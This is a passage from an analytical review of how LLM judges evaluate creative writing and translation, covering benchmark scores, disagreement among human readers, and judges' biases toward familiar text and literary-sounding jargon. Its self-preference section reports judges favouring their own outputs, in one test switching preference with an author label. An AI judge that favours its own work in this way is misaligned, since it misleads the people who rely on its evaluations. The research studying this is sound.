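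The way the texts were labelled probably affects accuracy too. Language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and may have learned what its users like. For WritingPreferenceBench, however, the annotators followed detailed guidelines, while the judges got only three broad criteria. The guidelines count a text as formulaic if every paragraph begins with a subheading, or if it uses technical words such as "quantum" out of place. A judge that treats subheadings as a sign of good organisation would repeatedly prefer the wrong text, which could bring its score below 50%. Baig and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch with research proposals, where models and experts interpreted the same rubric differently.

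Another explanation, from Ying and colleagues, is that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors. They infer this because the models reach 95% on RewardBench but only 52.7% when responses with obvious errors are removed. This is plausible, but the two benchmarks also differ in subjects, criteria and labels, so the 42-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of removing errors. A fairer test would restore the discarded 15% of responses and measure how much the scores rise. LitBench suggests that the effect may be modest for stories. Fein and colleagues kept flawed stories in the data, yet found that bad grammar and incoherence weren't typical of the losing stories.

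*The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (September 2026) reports a small experiment in which human reviewers and an LLM judge compared the same 30 pairs of machine-written texts on two criteria. In 63% of pairs, they agreed on which text better followed the instructions (weighted kappa 0.54). In 40%, they agreed on which was the better piece of creative writing (weighted kappa 0.08). Only the criterion changed, so unfamiliar writing can't explain the difference.

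These figures are rough because they come from only 30 pairs, with one reviewer for each. When the order of the texts changed, the judge kept its verdict on quality in 83% of pairs and its verdict on instructions in 77%. Its verdicts on quality were therefore fairly stable, but they differed from the reviewers' verdicts.

### Asking a judge to score creativity

Researchers also ask judges to rate the creativity of one text at a time. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared this method with three automatic measures: perplexity, which Mao and colleagues used on exam mistakes; the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text's phrasing doesn't appear on the web; and a measure of repeated grammatical patterns. In the test of creative writing, each method had to distinguish 150 film plots written by people from 150 written by language models. The researchers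 counted all the human plots as creative and all the machine plots as uncreative.

The paper's best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated each plot from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and originality. When a plot counted as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality, the judge was right 51% of the time, which the paper describes as close to random guessing.

Most of that failure comes from the threshold. Only three of the 300 plots scored high enough to be called creative, and people had written all three. The judge still rated human plots higher on average, at 2.69 compared with 2.02 for machine plots, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, it would rate a random human plot above a random machine plot about three times in four. When annotators picked the more creative item from random pairs in these datasets, they agreed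 with the labels 73% of the time.

The automatic measures had different weaknesses. Perplexity barely distinguished the two groups, averaging 7.0 for the human plots and 7.4 for the machine ones. The Creativity Index separated them well, averaging 0.72 for the human plots and 0.53 for the machine ones, but much of the difference disappeared when Lu and colleagues counted longer phrases as well as short ones. It also failed to distinguish unusual solutions to practical problems from ordinary ones (0.76 and 0.75), so it seems to measure new wording more than new ideas.

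The judge's bigger problem was inconsistency. When asked both whether a solution to a practical problem was "conventional" and whether it was "unconventional", it gave contradictory verdicts about 20% of the time. It also gave accepted and rejected research papers almost the same average score.

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested a harder task, ranking stories by how creative readers found them. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated 100 human-written stories on 11 qualities, each in a separate prompt. The researchers compared its ratings with readers' using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which was 0.31 for richness of detail, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge gave all 100 machine-written stories full marks for creativity, so its scores couldn't rank them.

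The low correlations are partly due to the human ratings. Each story had only 2.2 on average, and with so few, its mean score depends a lot on who happened to read it. Even a perfect judge's scores would have correlated imperfectly with these labels. Llama 3.3, the only judge in the study, was also an old and fairly weak model by August 2026. The full marks are clearer evidence of a problem with the judge, because they don't depend on the human ratings.

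### Literary translation

A judge has more to check in a translation, because it can compare the text with the original. But good literary translators often depart from the original on purpose, and a judge may mistake this for an error. *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 for this mistake.

The study used six texts of roughly 100 to 180 words from poems, short stories and thrillers in English and Russian. Each had a human translation, a machine translation by GPT-4o and a machine translation corrected by a professional. The target languages were Dutch and Catalan, though the results for Russian into Catalan weren't ready. Professional literary translators marked the errors and could also praise solutions they found especially good. GPT-5.2 then marked errors in the same translations.

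GPT-5.2, the judge, marked 325 errors and the professionals marked 284, but they agreed on only 92. The professionals found about three times as many errors in the machine translations as in the human ones (157 against 49), while GPT-5.2 found nearly equal numbers (109 and 104). GPT-5.2's error counts would therefore give almost no idea of which translations the professionals thought were better.

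The professionals praised 38 solutions, but GPT-5.2 marked 15 of these as errors, seven of them major. It also objected to sensible adaptations. The human translator into Dutch changed the American "second floor" to "first floor", following European numbering. GPT-5.2 called this a mistake but accepted the literal "second floor" in the machine translation. It also objected when translators converted feet into metres. European floor numbering is a matter of fact, so some of GPT-5.2's errors were not differences of taste.

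In another test, GPT-5.2 judged whether a translator had handled a difficult phrase creatively, reproduced it or left it out. It agreed with human annotators on 359 of 564 phrases, or 64%. Always answering "reproduced" would have scored 62%, and GPT-5.2's chance-corrected agreement works out at only 0.24.

GPT-5.2 was harshest on poetry, where it marked 137 errors and the professionals marked 84. On thrillers, it marked 93 and they marked 107. Gerrits and colleagues suggest that it has more trouble with more literary writing. This fits the other results, but there were only two poems and two thrillers.

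The study is also limited because it is small and the professionals who marked the errors had also produced the human translations. They may have been kinder to their own or a colleague's work, which could exaggerate the gap between human and machine translations. That leniency can't explain why GPT-5.2 objected to a correct floor number.

A study with ordinary readers reached a similar conclusion. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) found that automatic measures, including LLM judges, failed to predict which translation readers preferred and tended to favour the machine's. Readers were little better than chance at telling the two apart, with 17 of 30 guesses correct. They tended to prefer whichever version they believed a person had written, so their preferences weren't based on the text alone.

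## How much of the error is disagreement among human readers?

Researchers score LLM judges of writing against human readers who disagree with one another, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%. In one study of verdicts on stories, this disagreement accounts for roughly half of the judge's apparent error. The other half arises because the judge misses preferences that the readers share. But these shared preferences differ between groups of readers, and experts sometimes prefer one text while ordinary readers prefer the other.

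### The highest score a perfect judge could get

Suppose 70% of readers prefer the first of two stories. An ideal judge picks the story that the majority prefers. If a benchmark takes its label from one random reader, that label matches the majority 70% of the time, so the ideal judge scores 70%.

A vote among several readers gives a better label. With three readers, the vote matches the population's majority when all three side with it or when exactly two do:

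0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If 70% of readers prefer one text in a pair, a majority vote of five randomly chosen readers will pick that text 83.7% of the time. Over a large set of such pairs, an ideal judge would match the five-reader vote no more often than that. Two readers chosen at random would agree on only 58% of these pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), so a 70% majority is a weaker consensus than it sounds.

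The table shows the ideal judge's score for populations that agree less or more.

| How the benchmark gets its label | 60% side with the majority | 70% side with the majority | 80% side with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Vote of three | 65% | 78% | 90% |
| Vote of five | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| Three readers, keeping only unanimous pairs | 77% | 93% | 98% |

Real judges also make mistakes of their own. If a judge picks the majority's choice with probability q, and the label matches that choice with probability L, then

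score = qL + (1 − q)(1 − L)

The second term covers pairs where the judge and the label are both wrong and so agree. A judge that is right about the majority 90% of the time would score 73% against labels from three readers in the 70% case. Noisy labels pull any score towards 50%, but they can't push a good judge's score below it.

All of this assumes that readers depart from the majority at random. If they depart from it because of stable tastes, a judge trained on the same few annotators could learn those tastes and beat the limit.

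Some benchmarks keep only the pairs on which readers agree. Requiring three readers to be unanimous raises the limit in the 70% case from 78% to 93%, but discards 63% of the pairs. Noisy labels are unlikely to explain a low score on a benchmark filtered this way. However, a high score can overstate how well the judge would do on all pairs, because the filter tends to remove the hardest ones. WritingPreferenceBench required two of three annotators to agree, which always happens unless someone calls a tie, so its minimum gap in scores probably removed more pairs than the agreement rule did.

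### Experts and ordinary readers

The calculation assumes that readers form a single population with a single majority. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, by Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, reports two groups of readers with opposite majorities. In the study, 60 people and 60 language models wrote stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to use three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot.

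That produced 431 usable stories. Two psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience served as the experts and rated every story without being told who wrote it. Ninety-six crowd workers rated 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 also rated all 431. The table shows the average creativity ratings on a five-point scale.

| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by models |
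|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| LLM judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The LLM judges had the same preference as the non-experts, by a wider margin. On a benchmark that paired human stories with machine ones, the judges would score well against the crowd workers' labels but worse than chance against the experts', a reversal that random disagreement can't produce.

It is less clear that expertise caused it. Experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed more from the others written for the same three words. Non-experts and models gave those stories lower ratings, and they gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words. But the machine stories were longer and more alike (the phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them), so these patterns may largely reflect whether a person or a machine wrote each story.

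The experts also read all 431 stories, while the average non-expert read about 14. A reader who has seen the same opening dozens of times will find it less creative. The experts could tell human from machine stories 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the non-experts, so a dislike of machine writing may have lowered some of the experts' ratings.

A larger study gives stronger evidence of the difference between the groups. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same from a prompt. 28 readers with the writers' training and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which.

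The paper reports odds ratios, which work out at the trained readers choosing the machine excerpt for writing quality about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%. The trained readers also agreed with each other far more, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. When the two choices are about equally common, the most that an ideal judge could agree with a single reader is

(1 + √kappa) / 2

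The limit is about 64% for the general readers and over 80% for the trained ones, so changing who labels the pairs moves it by nearly 20 points, even if the texts stay the same.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works. This time both groups preferred the machine's excerpts for quality, the trained readers 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. So the trained readers had objected to features of the prompted text, such as its clichés, which the fine-tuned model largely avoided, and not to machine writing in general. The groups' tastes also overlap, and on these excerpts a judge could have agreed with the majority of both.

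In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) argue that disagreements among readers are meaningful and should not be treated as noise. They combined five datasets, with 101 readers and 1,471 stories, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 features of the text. The readers fell into two clusters. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the other, mostly experts, cared more about rhythm, emotional tone and the variety of themes.

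This evidence is weaker than it appears, because none of the five datasets had both lay readers and professional critics. The critics read stories from the *New Yorker* and film synopses by an established novelist, while the lay readers read synopses by ordinary writers or stories from a large crowdsourced collection. The clusters may therefore partly reflect differences between the texts rather than between the readers. A proper test would require both groups to read the same stories, as Chakrabarty and colleagues arranged.

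### Professional and amateur poems

*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o on 90 poems in three groups of 30. The first group came from *Poetry*, a leading English-language magazine, the second from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem, and the third from a website for beginners, where the poems had received no positive feedback. The labels therefore reflect editors' decisions rather than agreement among a panel of readers.

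Lamb, Brown and Clarke had assembled the poems for a 2015 experiment in which non-expert crowd workers rated them. The workers tended to rank the amateur poems above the professional ones. Their quality ratings had a rank correlation of −0.33 with the standing of the venue. Of nine criteria, only novelty had a positive correlation (0.38).

Sawicki and colleagues gave each model 100 sets of 15 poems, with five from each group, and asked for a score for each poem and a ranked list. They averaged each poem's results over all the sets that included it. For quality, the correlation with venue reached 0.87 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Most of the separation was between amateur and published work. With 15 points for first place in a set and 1 for last, Claude gave the *Poetry* poems an average of 11.7, those from the smaller magazines 9.1, and the amateur ones 3.3.

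These correlations may be too high. The prompts asked for a list of authors and titles, so the models apparently saw the poets' names, and a well-known name would reveal the venue. The published poems may also have been in the models' training data. Another of the paper's tests gave the models one poem at a time with a description of the three kinds of venue, in a prompt that doesn't mention an author. Claude put 60% of the poems in the right group and GPT-4o 52%, compared with 33% for guessing. Their correlations with venue were 0.57 and 0.62. This result is less impressive but more trustworthy, and it still puts the models much closer to the editors than the crowd workers were.

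The source of the writing may explain why models agree with editors about poems and with crowd workers about stories. People wrote all 90 poems, while the story study compared human writing with machine writing. A model could recognize professional poetry and still overrate machine-written prose. The two studies also define expertise differently, so they don't show whether this explanation is right.

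### When more than one answer is defensible

Readers can also disagree because the benchmark makes them choose one answer when they would accept either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how this affects tests of LLM judges. It contrasts a forced choice, where a rater has to pick one option, with a "response set", where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

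A forced choice hides how many readers would have accepted either story. Suppose 100 readers compare two stories. Forty think only story A could reasonably win, 20 think only story B could, and 40 would accept either. If those 40 must choose and all pick B because it is shorter, B wins by 60 to 40, even though 80 readers would have accepted A and only 60 would have accepted B. The benchmark then counts A as the wrong answer and rewards a judge that also breaks ties by length, even if that judge can't otherwise tell which story is better.

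The forced choices alone can't show the problem, because the same 60 to 40 result could come from 60 readers who think only B is defensible and 40 who think only A is. Infinitely many patterns of underlying opinion fit any one set of forced choices.

Guerdan and colleagues had commercial models judge items from 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and the fluency of summaries, with both kinds of instruction. The models differed widely in how they broke ties. When a model had to choose one answer and rated a summary "not fluent", the estimated chance that it would also accept "fluent" as reasonable ranged from 10% to 53% across models.

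This can change which judge looks best. On the fluency task, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched people's forced choices most closely by one common measure. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most accurate estimate of how many summaries were fluent, and choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead would have added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. Across all the tasks, picking a judge by its agreement with forced choices gave results up to 31% worse than picking it by response sets.

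The size of the effect on real benchmarks is uncertain. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers simulated their response sets under a range of assumptions, and none of the tasks was creative writing. The problem seems likely to arise with stories, though, since a reader can easily think two of them are equally good in different ways. The remedies take fairly little work. A benchmark can offer a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option. If the forced choices already exist, collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items worked almost as well in the simulations as having response sets for every item.

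### Noisy labels or a missed standard?

LLM judges may score poorly on creative writing because the labels are mostly noise, in which case no judge could do much better, or because readers share a standard that the judges miss. Both explanations are partly right, and several observations help to tell them apart.

Human readers often agree so little about stories that their disagreement is a plausible explanation for the error. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) cites an earlier study in which three people rated stories on six criteria. The reliability of their averaged ratings was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. Even a perfect judge's correlation with such ratings is limited to about the square root of their reliability, which is 0.53 for surprise.

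Agreement depends on the criterion, however. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists an experiment in which five readers rated the suspense of sentences in 200 stories, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.52 to 0.57. Agreement also depends on how well the raters understand the task. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Rating Roulette* that experts rating news summaries had an agreement of only 0.41 in their first round but 0.71 in their second. As with the research proposals that experts discussed in pairs, some of the initial disagreement evidently wasn't a difference of taste.

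Readers are also more likely to disagree about texts that are close in quality. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers of Korean essays all gave every language model a higher average score than the students, by 9 to 31 points, but they ranked the models differently. A benchmark of closely matched texts will therefore have noisier labels.

Noise in the labels can't account for the lowest scores. The prompted judges on WritingPreferenceBench averaged 54%. If labels from three annotators match the choice of most readers 78% of the time, the formula for an imperfect judge implies that these judges agreed with most readers on only 57% of pairs. For a perfect judge to score 54%, the labels would have to match most readers' choice only 54% of the time, which is little better than chance. Noise also can't explain scores well below 50%, such as o3's on the Chinese pairs.

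One-sided errors are another sign that the error comes from the judge, because random disagreement among readers would add noise to individual ratings without shifting the averages in one direction. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, the readers' average ratings slightly favoured the machine stories on ten of the 11 qualities, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. The judge's ratings favoured the machine stories significantly on all 11, and by a wider margin than the readers' ratings on nine.

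The most direct test measures how much people agree on the same items the judge rates. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a study of stories' psychological depth in which people agreed strongly, at 0.72, but the models' ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.51 on average. By the same square-root rule, a perfect judge could have reached about 0.85, so the models were missing something the readers shared.

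*Spoiler Alert* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate how much of an LLM judge's error is disagreement among human readers. Pairs of annotators gave yes-or-no verdicts on 600 items about stories and agreed on 70.5% of them, for a kappa of 0.395. The judge's kappa with individual annotators averaged 0.257, and rose to 0.362 on the 423 items where both annotators agreed. The paper compares 0.362 with the annotators' 0.395 and concludes that the judge is essentially indistinguishable from another human.

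That comparison is unfair to the humans, because another person would also have scored higher on the items where two people already agreed. Three yes-or-no verdicts either all match or contain exactly one matching pair. If u is the share of items on which three people would all give the same verdict, then

0.705 = u + (1 − u)/3

which makes u equal to 0.558. A third person would therefore match two who already agreed on 0.558/0.705, or 79%, of those items. If yes and no are about equally common, that is a kappa of 0.58, well above the judge's 0.362.

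By the same figures, about half of the judge's apparent error comes from disagreement among the annotators. With yes and no equally common, a kappa of 0.257 means that the judge matched an individual annotator about 63% of the time, so it was marked wrong on about 37% of verdicts. Annotators who agree with each other on 70.5% of items each side with the majority about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.705. An ideal judge, which always gave the majority answer, would therefore still have been marked wrong on about 18% of verdicts. If some items were much more contentious than others, the ideal judge would have matched annotators less than 82% of the time, and disagreement would account for more of the error.

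Some of the judge's half of the error may also be random. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each with the same prompts. On MT-Bench, the most consistent judge, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. But taking the majority vote of the three runs raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points on a test of whether summaries were factually consistent. If judges of stories behave similarly, rerunning them and taking the majority vote would remove only a little of the error.

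Trained models provide a final check on how much of the error is disagreement among readers, because no model can learn to predict random votes. On LitBench, the best trained reward models scored 78% and the best prompted judge scored 73%. An ideal judge could therefore score at least 78%, so at least five points of the prompted judge's error came from missing a pattern that the trained models learned, though that pattern may be only one forum's taste.

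## Do judges favour text that resembles what they know?

To some extent, they do. In several studies, LLM judges gave higher marks to text they could easily predict, and their choices depended on predictability more than people's did. But predictable text is also often better, and nobody has yet shown that predictability itself raises marks. In creative writing, many errors are better explained by judges rewarding features such as rich detail and literary vocabulary, whether or not these improve the text.

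### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

A common explanation for judges' errors on unfamiliar material is that judges apply knowledge and habits from their training data to it. This explanation could mean three things, and each predicts different errors.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The judge doesn't know enough to check the text | Errors are most common on questions the judge can't answer itself, and supplying the missing fact removes them |
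| Familiarity | The judge treats predictable text as better text | Of two equally good texts, the judge picks the one it finds easier to predict, so judges that find different texts predictable will disagree |
| Misleading cues | The judge relies on features that go with quality only in its training data | Adding such a feature raises the score, even if it makes the text worse or harder to predict |

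An LLM judge might prefer a smooth machine-written story about a shipwreck to a better one by a retired sailor for several reasons. It may lack the knowledge to tell that the sailor describes the rigging correctly. It may favour the machine's more predictable sentences, or it may have learned to associate vivid adjectives with good writing. Explaining the rigging to the judge would help only if it lacked that knowledge, and cutting the adjectives from the machine's story would help mainly if the judge relied on them.

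Fine-tuned judges that behave like classifiers are an extreme case of relying on cues. In the published examples from the high-school maths exams, Gemini marked far too generously. A preference for familiar text explains this poorly, because it would lead judges to mark students' unusual working too harshly.

### Missing knowledge

On tasks with checkable answers, judges are usually more accurate when they can solve the problem themselves, so missing knowledge probably explains many of their errors. It may also explain some self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, beyond their merit. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers to separate cases where a judge's own answer was better from cases where it was worse. Strong models often favoured their own answers because those answers were better. Judges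 favoured their own worse answers particularly on tasks they had failed themselves.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can check. Some were code tests, and others were simple instructions such as using no commas. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing outputs by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

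GPT-5's ratio was 20 for code. For the simple instructions it was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, so there may have been no effect. Only two of the 12 judges had a clear self-preference on the simple instructions. This pattern is consistent with missing knowledge causing self-preference, because spotting a comma takes no expertise, whereas a model that misunderstood a programming problem when writing the code will probably misunderstand it again when judging. GPT-5's ratio for code may be high partly because its failures are subtler than other models'. But when Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed, the ratio was still between 5 and 12.

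Missing knowledge is a weaker explanation for judges' errors about stories. A judge can misread a historical detail or a joke, but usually no single fact would show it which of two stories is better.

### Do judges favour text they find predictable?

Researchers usually measure predictability by perplexity. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. If these probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

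perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in seven, its perplexity on that text is 7, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely options each time. A model usually has low perplexity on its own writing, so studying self-preference was a natural way to look for an effect of familiarity.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then compare the summaries in pairs. For any two models, the average confidence each had that its own summary was better added up to more than 100%. If both judged by the same standard, the total would be 100%. For example, if GPT-4 were 70% confident in its own summaries over GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 would be 30% confident in its own. At least one model in each pair must therefore have favoured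 its own work. All three favoured their own summaries most strongly over human-written ones, but there were no human ratings for comparison, so the human summaries may have been worse.

The same study tested whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. Panickssery and colleagues also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then favoured whichever summary carried their own name. The summaries themselves hadn't changed, so their predictability can't explain why the judges' preference switched with the labels.

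*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposed that the real cause of self-preference is how predictable the text is to the judge. The study used pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other model's. The paper measures bias as the difference between these rates, and GPT-4's, at 0.52, was the highest of the eight models tested.

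This measure can give an accurate judge a high bias score. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, or 88%. Suppose that its answer was better in 95% of pairs, and that each vote had a 92% chance of being right. People would then have preferred it in 88% of pairs, as they did. But a perfect judge would have agreed with only 38% of the votes against GPT-4's answer, because most of those votes would have been mistakes. The perfect judge's bias score would have been 0.62, higher than GPT-4's.

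The perplexity results don't depend on that measure. Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by how much the two answers differed in perplexity, and checked how often the judge and the human voters chose each answer. They couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they used six small open models as judges. Four of the six models' choices depended more on perplexity than people's choices did, as did those of several Llama models added later. For most of the six, whether the judge had written one of the answers made little difference.

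Wataoka and colleagues conclude that judges favour their own text because it is familiar to them. The evidence is suggestive, but they didn't vary the perplexity of the answers, so something else about an answer could make it both predictable and attractive to the judge. Their discussion also raises the other two explanations. One is that surprising text may come from subjects the judge doesn't understand. The other is a habit from training, which seems to explain one example better than a preference for predictable words does. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 preferred its own answer, which began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, to the plain list that people preferred.

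*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) controls better for quality. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 models judged answers from all four families to 194 requests, giving 9,312 judgments. Qwen's answers were the strongest, so the Qwen judge could favour them without being biased. The researchers therefore compared how different judges treated the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. All four families' answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

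Judges also predicted their own family's answers better, giving the tokens about twice the probability on average. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the estimated same-family effect shrank by 61%. They warn that predictability didn't necessarily cause 61% of the bias. Models from one family learn from similar data, which could make the answers predictable and also teach the judge to reward their style.

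Pombal and colleagues found that matching answers on perplexity didn't remove self-preference. Among the quarter of answers that judges found most predictable, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 for code, though only 1.03 for medical conversations. For code, it was 1.88 when judges recognised an answer as their own and 0.72 when they didn't, so recognition predicted the bias well. However, the judges' own answers may still have been the most predictable ones within that quarter.

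### A judge that preferred machine-written stories

The study by Tutone and colleagues is the main recent evidence about stories. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and human readers rated 100 stories from Reddit and 100 by five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told who wrote them. They scored 11 qualities from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings for six of them.

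| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Richness of detail | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |

Readers rated the human and machine stories similarly, with clear differences only in authenticity and detail, but the LLM judge gave the machine stories nearly perfect ratings. The judge's ranking of the human stories agreed only weakly with the readers' ranking on creativity, and not at all on surprise.

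The judge's bias is clearest for novelty, where it rated the machine stories 0.70 points above the human ones, while readers rated them 0.15 above. For overall creativity, the gaps were almost the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for readers. The judge's 0.10 gap is statistically significant because its ratings hardly varied. That gap might have been larger on a longer scale, since the judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90, which left little room for higher ratings.

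Tutone and colleagues call the result self-preference, but the judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so it was favouring stories by other companies' models. Differences in the material may explain some of the bias. The machine stories were written from different prompts than the human ones. Readers could also choose between English and Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Those who chose Italian read the human stories in a translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which may have made those stories sound more like the machine ones.

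The judge's ratings for all 11 qualities tended to fall as perplexity rose, as we would expect if judges favour familiar text. But readers' ratings also fell slightly for almost every quality, with the strongest correlations for how well the story achieved its aim (−0.23) and richness of detail (−0.21). A judge that rates surprising text lower is therefore partly in line with readers.

Tutone and colleagues also analysed the human and machine stories separately. Among the human stories, both readers' and the judge's ratings still tended to fall as perplexity rose. Among the machine stories, readers' ratings had almost no relation to perplexity, and the judge's had a very slight positive one. But many of the judge's ratings of the machine stories were perfect scores, which left little variation to explain.

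### Detail, jargon and other cues

The same study gives some evidence that misleading cues affect the judge's ratings. Readers' ratings of creativity correlated most strongly with qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's correlated most strongly with richness of detail and not at all with surprise. A story can be full of detail without being creative, so the judge may have used detail as a proxy for creativity. However, the ceiling on its ratings makes these correlations less reliable.

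Tests that deliberately change a text are more informative. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes one by Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He took a plain description of a man walking in the rain who sees a surveillance camera, and added words from categories such as film noir and technical jargon. He then asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate the versions for literary quality. The models consistently rated nonsense higher, including phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum".

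Such odd combinations of words are presumably hard to predict, so a judge that only favoured predictable text would have preferred the text about the man in the rain. The result makes more sense if the models had learned to associate rare words and dark imagery with literary writing. Heilig's test doesn't show that people would do better, and the Cambridge researcher Henry Shevlin doubted that people are very different from the models.

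Other kinds of judge respond to similar cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) added particular features to answers to ordinary questions, then compared the choices of reward models and LLM judges with people's. Reward models differed most from people on jargon and vagueness, where the mismatch was over 50%, and least on structure, at about 15%. LLM judges differed most on length and vagueness. People evidently like well-structured answers too, so a preference for structure predicts their choices fairly well, but a preference for jargon does not.

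*AI is Misled by GenAI* tested how making AI-written answers less wordy affects their originality scores. It compared ideas from seven language models with ideas from 30 people on a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Four automated scoring tools rated the models' answers 1.46 standard deviations higher for originality than the people's. When the researchers made the models' answers less wordy but kept the core ideas, the lead fell to 0.80, so wording accounted for a little under half of it. These tools aren't prompted judges, but the same method would work on judges of stories.

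In *What is Good?* (2026), researchers damaged particular features of five canonical literary passages and had a DeepSeek model score the results. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered the scores only slightly, while damaging the structure or the narrative voice lowered them much more. This is some evidence that judges respond to more than surface features. But a model may recognise a famous passage even in simpler words, so the test would be more convincing with good writing that the model had never seen.

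### Following judges through their training

Post-training, which turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, tends to make its writing more uniform. It could also make the model favour that kind of writing when it acts as a judge. In September 2026, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used versions saved before post-training (the base model), after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and, for OLMo-2, after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

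Each version wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured the average surprise per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The stories became more predictable after post-training. Measured with the other family's base model, surprise fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr. After supervised fine-tuning, the perplexity of Zephyr's stories had dropped from about 8.2 to 4.9. For all ten prompts, surprise also fell at each stage up to DPO when each family's trained model scored its own family's stories.

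The same versions then acted as judges. Each compared 200 pairs of stories by the other family, in both orders. The researchers read off the probability that the judge gave to each story and fitted the formula

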